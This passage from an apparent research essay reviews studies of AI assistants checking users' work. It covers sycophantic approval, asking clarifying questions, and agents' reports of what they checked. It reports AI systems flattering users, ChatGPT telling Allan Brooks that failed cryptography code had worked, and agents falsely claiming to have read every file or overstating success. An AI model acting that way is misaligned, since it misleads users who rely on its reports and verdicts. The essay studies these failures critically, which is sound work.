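A simple model shows why missing criteria make this worse. Suppose that training scores each reply by

reward = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × approval

Telling the café owner that the growth rate is too high scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while "looks solid" scores 0.3 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval. The honest reply then wins whenever w, the weight on accuracy, is above 0.4. But a rater who doesn't know what the forecast is for may be unable to tell which reply is more accurate, and give both 0.6 for accuracy. "Looks solid" then wins on approval at any w below 1. These numbers are invented, but raters face this difficulty whenever a request leaves out its criteria.

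In experiments, people also rate agreeable assistants more highly. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be sycophantic, and one, the default, had no special instructions. On a five-point scale, people rated their satisfaction at 3.76 with the accuracy-first version and 4.41 with the default. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful, although it had been instructed to be respectful. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the default, perhaps because the default was already so agreeable.

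### Who wrote it, and whether they like it

Sharma and colleagues also designed a test that resembles the café owner's request. A model comments on a piece of work, then comments on the same piece after the user adds a remark such as "I really like this". The assessment should stay the same because the work hasn't changed.

Naveed and Fain ran this test on their four versions, using arguments, mathematical work and poems. A second model, GPT-4o, judged which of the two comments was more positive. If the remark had no effect, the comment made with it should be judged more positive about 50% of the time.

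| What the user added | Default: share of comments that became more positive | Accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" | 2.2% | 7.1% |

The user's feelings about the work influenced the model's review more than authorship did, making it more favorable when the user liked the work and harsher when they disliked it. An owner who writes "I hate this forecast, can you check it?" will probably get a harsher review than one who is proud of it. Telling the model to put accuracy first reduced the effect of liking much more than the effect of disliking.

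These percentages leave out ties and don't show how large the changes were. A comment can also become warmer while listing the same faults, so the table doesn't prove that the models changed their findings.

Experiments with a yes-or-no verdict avoid that problem. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code contained a security weakness, and varied only the text around the code. In one comparison, they attributed the code to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. The five open models, whose weights anyone can download, caught on average 18 percentage points more of the weaknesses when the code was attributed to the junior developer. The attribution made little difference to the three commercial models, and GPT 5.2 was slightly more likely to flag the senior engineer's code.

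### "Confirm this is right" and "find the error"

The wording of the task affected every model. Shahriar and colleagues asked the models either to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" or to "identify potential violations" of them. They used 435 pieces of vulnerable C and C++ code and 435 sound counterparts. The table shows how many more of each kind the models flagged when the prompt asked for violations:

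| Model | Vulnerable code flagged | Sound code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +5.6 points | +7.6 points |
| GPT 5.2 | +11.5 | +13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.9 | +23.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | +29.7 | +25.7 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +30.4 | +30.4 |

Asking a model to look for violations makes it catch more real faults, but also report about as many additional faults that don't exist. Across all the cues in the experiment, the two rates were very strongly correlated (r = 0.965). Shahriar and colleagues compare this to turning a volume knob, because the cue changes how readily a model labels code "vulnerable" without improving its ability to tell bad code from good. Jin and Chen found a similar shift towards rejection when they asked models for explanations and fixes.

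Even a correct verdict could rest on an invented fault. In nine cases, GPT 5.2 wrongly passed a piece of code under neutral wording, then correctly rejected it when told that a senior engineer wrote it. It identified the real weakness in only two of those cases and was partly right in two more.

Compared with a neutral request, "verify" lowered detection by only 3.5 points on average, while "identify violations" raised it by 16.1. Detection fell much further, by 25.4 points, when the request included a sentence about how recognising safe code keeps work moving and avoids false alarms. Users often write similar sentences that show which answer would be convenient, such as "I just need a quick check so I can send it tonight".

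Saying that somebody has already checked the work can be worse still. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) examines how models spot signs of poor design in code. When the prompt included a claim that the code had already passed an automated analysis, both models tested went along with it, and for some kinds of fault they found none at all. A café owner who adds "my accountant has already looked at this" may be giving useful background, but the assistant still has to do the sums.

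Rewording the request as "find everything wrong with this" is therefore a poor remedy, since it replaces false acceptances with false rejections. A neutral question is better. It also helps to ask where each fault is and how to confirm it, so that a reader can, for example, look up a spreadsheet cell and see whether the total really leaves out the last row.

### False theorems

Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because a false theorem is false whatever the user hopes. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) took problems from 2025 competitions and used a model to turn each one into a plausible but false statement. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined the results, leaving 501 statements. When eleven models were asked to prove them, GPT-5 gave supposed proofs of 28.5% and DeepSeek-V3.1 of 70.1%.

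Models accept false statements partly because they can't solve the underlying problems. On the problems that called for a full proof, GPT-5 accepted 20.8% of the false versions when it could solve the original, and 47.2% when it couldn't. To show that the instruction also mattered, Petrov and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false statement, and it tried to 97.7% of the time. They take this as clear evidence of sycophancy, though a model with no opinion about the theorem would also argue whichever side the user asked for.

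Telling the models to check each statement before proving it reduced the problem, by 34.4 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1. The weaker models accepted false theorems more often, by up to 15.6 points, when the researchers made it look as if the models had proposed the theorems themselves. So an assistant that drafted the café's forecast may be a poor choice to check it.

The best models have since improved a lot. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ask models to prove claims that recent research papers have refuted. GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in its 168 responses on the August 2026 set. It called the statement false in 77 and said it couldn't prove it in the other 91. The newest models still claim proofs when statements are true. In the September set, GPT-6.1 Sol claimed a full proof in 70 of 106 attempts at true statements and in 2 of 106 attempts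 at the corresponding false ones.

Other current models score much lower. A model that always gave up would score 66.7% on this test. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%. Gemini could score below 66.7% only if it often claimed a proof or changed the statement without saying so.

It isn't clear how much of this progress carries over to requests like "validate this". A theorem comes with its own criterion, which a model that has become better at mathematics can use to disagree with the user. Mathematical skill can't settle whether a forecast is "solid" when the user hasn't said what would make it so.

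### Allan Brooks

In August 2025, The New York Times described how a chatbot can go into a delusional spiral when someone keeps asking for a check and keeps getting approval. The article, which DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, draws on a transcript of more than 3,000 pages.

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his son showed him a video about it. The conversation moved on to physics, and ChatGPT called one of his remarks "incredibly insightful". Within hours it called his vague idea about numbers that change over time "revolutionary". Brooks hadn't finished high school and was sceptical. According to Futurism, he wrote, "What are your thoughts on my ideas and be honest," and asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy".

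Over 21 days and some 300 hours, Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. He also asked for proof, so ChatGPT wrote real programs to attack the encryption that protects payments. The programs failed, but ChatGPT said they had worked. Brooks believed he had found a danger to the internet and warned the US National Security Agency and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The only expert who answered, a mathematician at a US federal agency, asked to see evidence. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the formulas for the Times, said they blurred precise technical terms with informal meanings.

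Brooks eventually described the work to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero. He confronted ChatGPT again, and after a long exchange it admitted that the discovery wasn't real. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode, but Brooks's own therapist didn't think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional.

The April update doesn't explain ChatGPT's responses, because OpenAI had withdrawn it before the conversation about pi began on 6 May. When the Times gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the middle of the conversation, they responded much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had given Brooks a sound answer because he started a new conversation and told it the whole story in one message. Anyone who wants a real check of something they have developed with an assistant should probably ask in a new conversation, with the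 assistant's memory of earlier ones turned off.

Brooks's questions also made it easy for ChatGPT to approve of his work without testing it. "Do I sound crazy?" is about the person, and ChatGPT could answer it kindly without evaluating the formulas. Asking for proof was better, but he couldn't judge the proof he got. He needed a test whose result he could see for himself, such as having a friend encrypt a message and asking ChatGPT to read it.

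### When the user wants encouragement

Brooks wanted the truth and said so, but other people don't. For example, someone might write a poem for their mother's seventieth birthday, have it framed, and send it to an assistant an hour before the party, asking "Is this OK?"

There is a good case for saying yes. The poem is already behind glass, so it is too late to revise. It only has to please the poet's mother, and nobody chose to judge it by its metre. Even when there is time to revise, criticism may not improve the work. In a second study, Naveed and Fain had 198 people revise emails with feedback from the same four versions of the model. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used, although the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

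One objection is that the assistant is guessing what the user wants, and a wrong guess is hard to notice because people rarely complain about praise. Another is that users learn little from praise that nearly all work receives. If half of all poems are good, and an assistant praises 90% of the good ones and 80% of the rest, a poem it praises has a 53% chance of being good, up from only 50%. Poets who have written something good lose the most, because the assistant can no longer convincingly tell them so. Before its April update, OpenAI had already written in its guidelines that the assistant shouldn't be "a sponge that doles out praise", The Decoder reported.

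One compromise is to let the assistant adjust its tone but not its findings. Some evidence suggests the two can be separated. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) had a model rewrite people's comments on personal disputes to sound more open to the other person's view, and the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. Standard measures of sycophancy still rated the rewritten comments as much more sycophantic, so some of what those measures count as flattery may be good manners. OpenAI's approved reply to the irregular haiku also combines a kind tone with an honest finding.

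The compromise leaves open what the assistant may omit. Sincere praise for the second verse can still mislead if the assistant doesn't mention a serious fault. It should mention a fault if the user could still act on it and would want to, such as a misspelt name, since there is time to reprint the page. I would not require it to mention everything, because a list of weak rhymes an hour before the party would not help. If the user asks directly whether the poem is any good, the assistant should give its real opinion, as kindly as it likes.

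People who want only encouragement can say so. A user who says "It's already framed, so just tell me what you like about it" isn't asking for a check, and the assistant can answer honestly by naming things that are good. It should be slower to assume that work is finished when the user hasn't said so. For example, the café owner can still ring the bank and replace the forecast sent yesterday, even though it may look finished.

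## Do models ask when they should, and can users answer?

An assistant that can't tell whether the café owner wants scrutiny or approval, or who will read the forecast, can ask. For the question to help, the assistant has to notice that something is missing, choose to ask about it, and pick a question whose answer matters. The owner then has to be able and willing to answer. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, all four succeed only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

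Researchers have tested the steps separately, mostly with models answering questions or writing code rather than checking someone's work. Models do badly at different steps for different reasons, so telling them to ask more often helps less than one might expect.

### Noticing without asking

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, the collection of Google searches that Min and colleagues had sorted into ambiguous and clear ones. In one test the models answered the questions, and in another they judged whether each question was ambiguous. These are the results for five of the models:

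| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

GPT-4o recognised four in five of the ambiguous questions but asked for clarification on only one in 200. Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognise ambiguity better than their responses show. But that ability seems limited, since the middle column shows that GPT-4o also called most of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B could barely tell the two kinds apart. If these models had asked for clarification whenever they called a question ambiguous, they would have interrupted people who asked clear questions nearly as often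 as they helped people who asked ambiguous ones.

The last column may also make the models look worse than they are. The models were prompted to answer directly, and a reply that covered every reading of a question would have counted as a direct answer. All five models are at least a generation old.

In a second round, the models also received Wikipedia passages about each question. Their answers improved, but most models asked even less often, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. An uploaded file might also make an assistant less likely to ask before checking work. A spreadsheet full of figures gives the assistant plenty to work on but doesn't mention that the bank has rules.

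The models also misidentified what was missing. They attributed the ambiguity to a name shared by several things more often than people did, and to unclear scope less often. An example of unclear scope is whether a question about fighting in the First World War meant a continent or a single battle. Scope is also much of what a request like "validate this" leaves out.

In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), Herlihy, Neville and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chats. It rated more than 23% as severely underspecified, meaning that a good answer depended on an important fact the user hadn't given. One user, for example, wanted parking near 72nd St without naming the city. GPT-4 usually answered such requests directly.

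Herlihy and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to guess rather than ask. The people who rate replies for training usually judge one reply at a time, so a guess looks helpful to them, but they don't see how a question would improve the next reply. Similarly, raters who can't tell whether a review is accurate tend to favor a flattering one.

They also estimated how much asking would help, using simulated users who wanted a film that met up to four requirements but mentioned only some of them. When the request gave one requirement or none, GPT-4's final suggestions met more of them if it asked a few questions first. Those questions were also shorter than its direct answers, which it tended to pad with explanations and long lists. However, they measured usefulness by the share of requirements met, and no real users said whether they were satisfied.

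### Coding agents

Coding agents work in conditions closer to the café's, because they can look things up in files before asking. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real reports of software problems, each with tests that show whether an agent has fixed it. A model wrote a vaguer summary of each report. Agents received either the full report or the summary, and could ask questions of a simulated user who had the full report.

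With a neutral prompt, the agent could ask questions if anything was unclear. With a strong prompt, it was told that asking was critical to success. A question counts as missed if the agent had only the summary and didn't ask, and as needless if it had the full report and asked anyway.

| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
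|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When encouraged to ask questions, Llama asked about almost everything and Qwen's behavior didn't change. Claude Sonnet 3.5 skipped far fewer necessary questions but asked many more unnecessary ones, much as models told to look for violations find more real faults but also report more that don't exist. Only Claude Sonnet 4 both skipped fewer necessary questions and asked fewer unnecessary ones.

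Every model solved more of the vague problems when the researchers required it to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on these problems rose to 89% of its rate with the full reports. The agents were therefore much better at using answers than at judging when they needed them. The main exception was Qwen 3 Coder, which sometimes asked which files to change and then searched for them anyway. It solved 52% of the problems where it had obtained the file locations and 55% of those where it hadn't.

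*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions of everyday coding-agent use from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. The programmers interrupted it, corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 50%.

Some of those complaints were about ordinary bugs, which no question would have prevented, and some programmers may prefer correcting a first attempt to answering questions beforehand. The complaints therefore don't show that the agent should have asked a question in half of its turns.

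Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable picture, based on 500,000 sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues were surprised to find so much less asking in their data. Their volunteers may differ from Anthropic's customers, and both teams relied on language models to classify each turn.

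Anthropic also classified why Claude Code stopped. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request. An agent that has explored the files can describe the options it found, which is probably easier than noticing that the request is missing something.

### Choosing what to ask

In August 2026, Huang and colleagues tested how models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, choose which questions to ask. They used about 9,000 tasks in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In the logic puzzles, models mistook an incomplete puzzle for a complete one only 0.6% of the time, but they underestimated how much was missing. When a puzzle lacked two facts, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

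The models were worse at saying which facts they needed. When asked to name the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer, no model was right more than 40% of the time with two facts missing, or 20% with three. Telling them how many facts to look for helped only a little. The models could solve the puzzles once they had the facts, so their weakness was in choosing questions, not in reasoning from the answers.

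A bad first question usually did little harm if the second one was good. When the first question missed and the second asked for a needed fact, 12 of 14 models got enough information at a rate within five percentage points of their rate when the first question was right. Stopping too soon was a more serious failure. For example, an assistant might ask the café owner whether the forecast is for a lender, hear "yes", and start checking without asking about the lender's rules.

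In the medical tasks, models that asked for all the right facts in the wrong order gave worse final answers, because an early finding can determine which test is relevant next. Likewise, "How many months do they want?" makes sense to the owner only after the assistant has established who "they" are.

Even a relevant question is useless if the user can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) studied this with shortened software reports like those in Ambig-SWE. A question counted as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see or copy, such as an error message or a version number, while unanswerable ones were about the program's inner workings, such as the order in which its hidden components run.

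By this measure, only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable. The true figure could be higher, since people may know things they didn't put in a report, or lower, since they may have copied in details they don't understand.

The researchers then trained a small model to ask better questions. They rewarded questions that weren't redundant or generic, could be answered from the full report, and were about the kinds of information most closely linked to success. A separate coding agent received the answers and tried to fix the problem.

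| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| The small trained model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| The small model, trained without the reward for answerable questions | 2.5 | 24.4% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

Without the reward for answerable questions, asking was hardly better than not asking. In the café example, few owners would know the answer to "Which debt-service ratio does the lender apply?" "Can you paste the lender's letter?" is easier to answer, and the letter may contain the ratio.

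### Training with users who stop answering

The study of image requests by M R and colleagues, published in October 2026, trained a model for users who will answer only a few questions. The training works like this:

1. A model splits a detailed description of a photograph into separate details.
2. Another model hides between 1 and 15 of them, choosing important details more often, and rewrites the rest as an ordinary request.
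3. The assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, asks questions. A simulated user who has the full description answers only what the assistant asks.
4. The assistant writes a final description, and a judge model counts how many of the hidden details it includes.

The reward for a conversation is the share of hidden details that the assistant recovered:

reward = hidden details recovered ÷ hidden details in total

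The researchers ran 32 conversations for every request and compared each reward with the average for that request. A detail the assistant could have guessed without asking tends to appear in most of the 32 descriptions and raise the average, so recovering it earns little. A question that uncovers something most of the other conversations missed earns more, and the assistant becomes more likely to ask similar questions.

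Some of the simulated users lost patience. If the assistant may ask at most B questions, the chance that such a user answers no more than b of them is

(b ÷ B)^1.5

With a limit of ten questions, about 35% of these users answer five or fewer.

When the assistant could ask one question for each hidden detail and the user answered every one, training raised the share of those details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask anything, training made little difference (14.8% before and 13.6% after), so the assistant had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. With impatient users, the trained assistant still recovered 69.1%.

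Training with impatient users gave no clear benefit. The version trained that way recovered 65.9% from impatient users, slightly less than the version trained with patient ones. Both versions stopped too early when they could choose how many questions to ask, which lowered their recovery by 7 to 13 percentage points. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in much larger models.

This method would be hard to apply to "validate this", because it requires a complete statement of what the user wanted, part of which is then hidden. A photograph can serve as that statement. For a check, somebody would first have to collect files along with the criteria their owners had in mind, and the owners may not be able to list those criteria.

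### How many questions people answer

The same study offers some of the best evidence on how people respond to questions. In each of its 456 rounds with human participants, people could answer up to 15 questions. They answered a median of three, and in at least a quarter of the rounds they answered one or none. The trained assistant produced clearly better results than the untrained one when people answered three to five questions. When they answered one or none, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

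Three may be too high for the café owner. The participants were paid and promised a bonus for good results, while the owner may be closing up for the night. But the owner has far more at stake than someone describing a stranger's photograph.

People may not have a fixed limit on how many questions they will answer. Participants answered fewer questions when the questions were better, and M R and colleagues suggest that people keep answering until they feel they have said enough. That fits the earlier finding that pointless questions bothered annotators more than long ones did.

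Most of the other results in this field come from simulated users, who are unusually cooperative. In Ambig-SWE, the simulated user always replied, if only to say that it didn't have the information. Herlihy and colleagues assumed that users were willing and able to answer, and left it to later work to find out how many are. They cite older studies in which people responded to clarifying questions from search engines, but narrowing a search usually takes a few seconds, while finding a bank's letter to answer a question may take an evening.

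None of these studies measured how often people who ask a chatbot to check something leave its question unanswered. The five minutes allowed for a question in the rule for when to ask is therefore still a guess.

### Criteria that emerge during a check

People may also be unable to answer because they haven't settled on their criteria yet. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024) built EvalGen, a tool that helps people write tests for a language model's output. They noticed what they call "criteria drift", in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so people couldn't have listed them all in advance.

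If an assistant asks the café owner for criteria at the start, the owner might say that the sums should be right. Then the owner reads that the café would be full in the seventh month and replies, "But a third of that is cakes for the offices next door." Seats don't limit those sales, so the owner now wants to know whether the kitchen can bake that many cakes. The owner already knew about the offices but had no reason to mention them until the assistant compared sales with seats.

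This favours showing a first check before asking about criteria. The assistant can then ask something specific, such as "I compared your sales with your seats. Does anything you sell not need a seat?" If the owner never replies, they still have a check to read, which they might not if the assistant had opened with a question.

The programmers in SWE-chat behaved somewhat like this. A language model sorted the sessions by how the user behaved, and in the most common type, the user kept a steady goal but corrected the agent's work in detail. Users who changed their goal partway through accounted for only 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. If people who want a check are similar, they can say at the start what the work is for, and their criteria will become clear as they read the results. The comparison is loose, because many of the programmers'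 corrections were probably about plain mistakes.

Some apparent drift may be persuasion, if the owner has merely adopted a mistaken complaint from the assistant. A first check can also steer the conversation. If the assistant assumes that the forecast is for hiring a barista, the owner may argue about the barista's wages and forget to mention the bank. So when the assistant has little idea of the purpose, it has good reason to ask before checking.

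Showing a result first also suits only work that is cheap to redo, so a long overnight job still calls for an early question.

### Testing this on real checks

The experiment proposed earlier, on how well models guess a file owner's criteria, could be extended to settle this if the owners were there to answer questions. The assistant would handle each request in one of three ways, chosen at random:

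| What the assistant does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Asks one question, then checks | The person never answers and gets no check |
| Checks, then asks the same question | The first check steers the person's answer |
| Checks and states its assumptions, without asking | The person overlooks a wrong assumption |

The researchers would record whether users answered, how long they took, and whether the final check found the faults that mattered for the user's purpose. They would have to include users who never answered, because counting only those patient enough to reply would make asking first look better than it is. Some requests should already be complete, so that the study can count needless questions as well as those the model should have asked but didn't.

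To measure criteria drift, the interviewer who recorded each person's criteria before the check would ask for them again afterwards. Some of the new criteria would be real discoveries, and others would repeat what the assistant had said. The researchers could tell them apart by including a plausible but mistaken complaint in some of the first checks and correcting it before anyone acted on it. If many people added that complaint to their criteria, their other new criteria would deserve less trust.

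If most people answer an opening question and get a better check as a result, assistants should ask first. If many never reply, checking first would be the better default, even when the question is good. If people's answers change the verdict more often after they see a first check, an assistant that can ask only one question should ask it after that check.

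## Are reports of a check accurate, and do readers act on them?

A scope statement helps the café owner only if it is true and the owner acts on it. If the assistant writes "I recalculated every total" after recalculating half of them, the owner has less reason to check the other half than if it had written nothing. A true sentence about the lender's rules doesn't help an owner who reads only the verdict.

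AI agents often misreport what they did, even though an accurate report should be easy to write. An agent that opens files and runs commands leaves a record of each step, and it can usually still see that record when it writes its report.

### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents describe their own coverage accurately. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five jobs, each with a folder of files to review and some defects that the researchers planted:

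| Job | Files | Planted defects | One of the defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers |
| Review of infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm can't trigger its response |
| Release check for a payments service | 221 | 4 | A transfer goes out before the program checks who asked for it |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
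| Work plan for a software team | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

The prompts also asked agents to report how they had scoped the review, which amounts to asking for a scope statement. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three jobs involving code, for a total of 1,140 runs. Each folder fit within the context windows of the eight proprietary models, so they could have read everything.

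The researchers then searched the record of each run to see which files the agent had touched. Their test was lenient. A file counted as touched if a single line unique to it had appeared in the output of the agent's tools, so an agent could touch a file merely by searching the folder for a word. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). A judge model compared the final reports from those runs with the list of untouched files and sorted them into three groups:

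| What the agent did about the gap | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to have read everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together, these groups make up 80.4% of incomplete reviews, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Asking for a scope statement therefore didn't ensure that the statement was true. Even if agents had claimed complete coverage in all 366 runs where they touched every file, such a claim would have been true less than half the time (366 ÷ 775 ≈ 47%).

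Some of the false claims were bold. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that it had read all 240 proofs "in full" after opening only one of them. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", when it had opened only 175.

Omissions are harder to catch, because every sentence in the report may be true. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". It had, but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the agent, and the agent had not opened 85 of them. Under Grice's account of implicature, the reader will assume that the agent mentioned all 221 because it had examined them. A café owner who reads "I went through all twelve months" could make the same mistake.

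A few reports were very good. In another run on the proofs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 line by line and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you". It found two of the three planted errors.

The judge model was at least consistent. It sorted each incomplete run eight times and gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of them. When its answers varied, they mostly switched between false claims and omissions, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure.

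### Honest reports of poor checks

The researchers also counted how many planted defects each group missed:

| Coverage and report | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed to have read everything | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file, so their claims often hid something the user needed to know. The comparison is rough because it pools five jobs of different difficulty.

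The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects. Honesty didn't cause this, since admissions were more common in the proof review, where the planted errors were also harder to find. But an honest report can still describe a very poor check. An owner who learns that the assistant skipped half the forecast is better off than one who was misled, because they can look at that half or ask for another check, but the faults are still there. A developer who rewarded assistants only for admitting gaps might get accurate descriptions of shallow work.

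In 17.8% of the runs in which the agent touched every file, it still read fewer than half of the lines. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in their tools' output, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

Some agents read the faulty passage and still missed the defect. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, it sometimes approved the proof and described the bad step as if it were correct, apparently because it recognised a familiar argument and filled in what the step should have been. These reports also stated that every step had a justification, even though the bad step was the only one without one. An assistant could make the same error with the café's short total, which is labelled "total outgoings". If it knows what such a total should contain, it may not notice that the formula leaves out insurance.

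These rates probably overstate the risk for a file as small as the café's. The researchers chose large folders with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. Five jobs also can't represent everything people ask agents to review.

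### Splitting the reading among several agents

An agent can hand parts of a long job to subagents, which are copies of itself or other models that do their part and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested whether this helps by running three Claude models and three GPT models another 1,200 times. They required subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them in the rest.

| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
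|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Across all 600 runs in each condition, misleading reports fell from 276 (46%) to 183 (about 31%) with subagents, so a user would be better off with them. Delegation looks harmful to honesty in the last row because that row covers only the reviews that remained incomplete, and there were far fewer of those with subagents.

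The remaining gaps may also have been harder for the main agent to see. If a subagent skips three files and reports that it has finished, the main agent won't know unless it checks the subagent's record. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents working alone also misled users in most of their incomplete reviews.

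### Reports from everyday coding

OverclaimBench measures one kind of false claim, about which files an agent read. Yang and colleagues, whose FaithDetector checks agents' reports against their records, looked at a wider range in real coding sessions. The 339 challenged claims behind FaithDetector's taxonomy fall into four broad kinds:

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", when the agent had sent its changes to the wrong place |
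| Misreported observation | 13.3% | A count of 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | Blaming one audio component for silence without isolating it |
| Evidence from the wrong source or version | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of the old version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. Most of the claims described real work but exaggerated what it had achieved. In one case, an agent tested a plugin in isolation, with a stand-in for the real service, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the program would now start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. The researchers suggest stating the scope of the check by reporting that the isolated test passed and that startup in the real program still needs to be checked.

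To estimate how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues separately examined 435 reports, whether or not a user had complained. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24%) and three or more in 57. The sessions came from volunteers working on public projects, so the rate might differ for company code.

That percentage includes small errors such as a wrong count. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions, found severe misrepresentation of success in only about 2% of them. The two figures are compatible because the first counts reports with any unfaithful claim and the second counts sessions with a serious one. A rate of harmful claims would be more useful than either figure to someone deciding whether to trust a report.

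Correcting a false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long repairs raised the average. These figures cover only false claims that users noticed and challenged, and exclude the time users spent reading, thinking and testing. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages while dealing with these problems, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions.

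### When the tool misleads the agent

An agent can also give a false report in good faith, because it has only its tools' output to go on. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive whose search tool returned at most 20 documents. The archive had 4,772 matches for the year 1920, but the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)". Another tool reported searching the "FULL text" of a document after reading only the first million characters.

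Jeffries gave three models the same search results in two wordings, one that left out the tool's limits and one that stated them, and counted the answers that contained an unsupported claim:

| What the first wording left out | Limits left out | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the text the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| How many results it had cut off | 62% | 0% |
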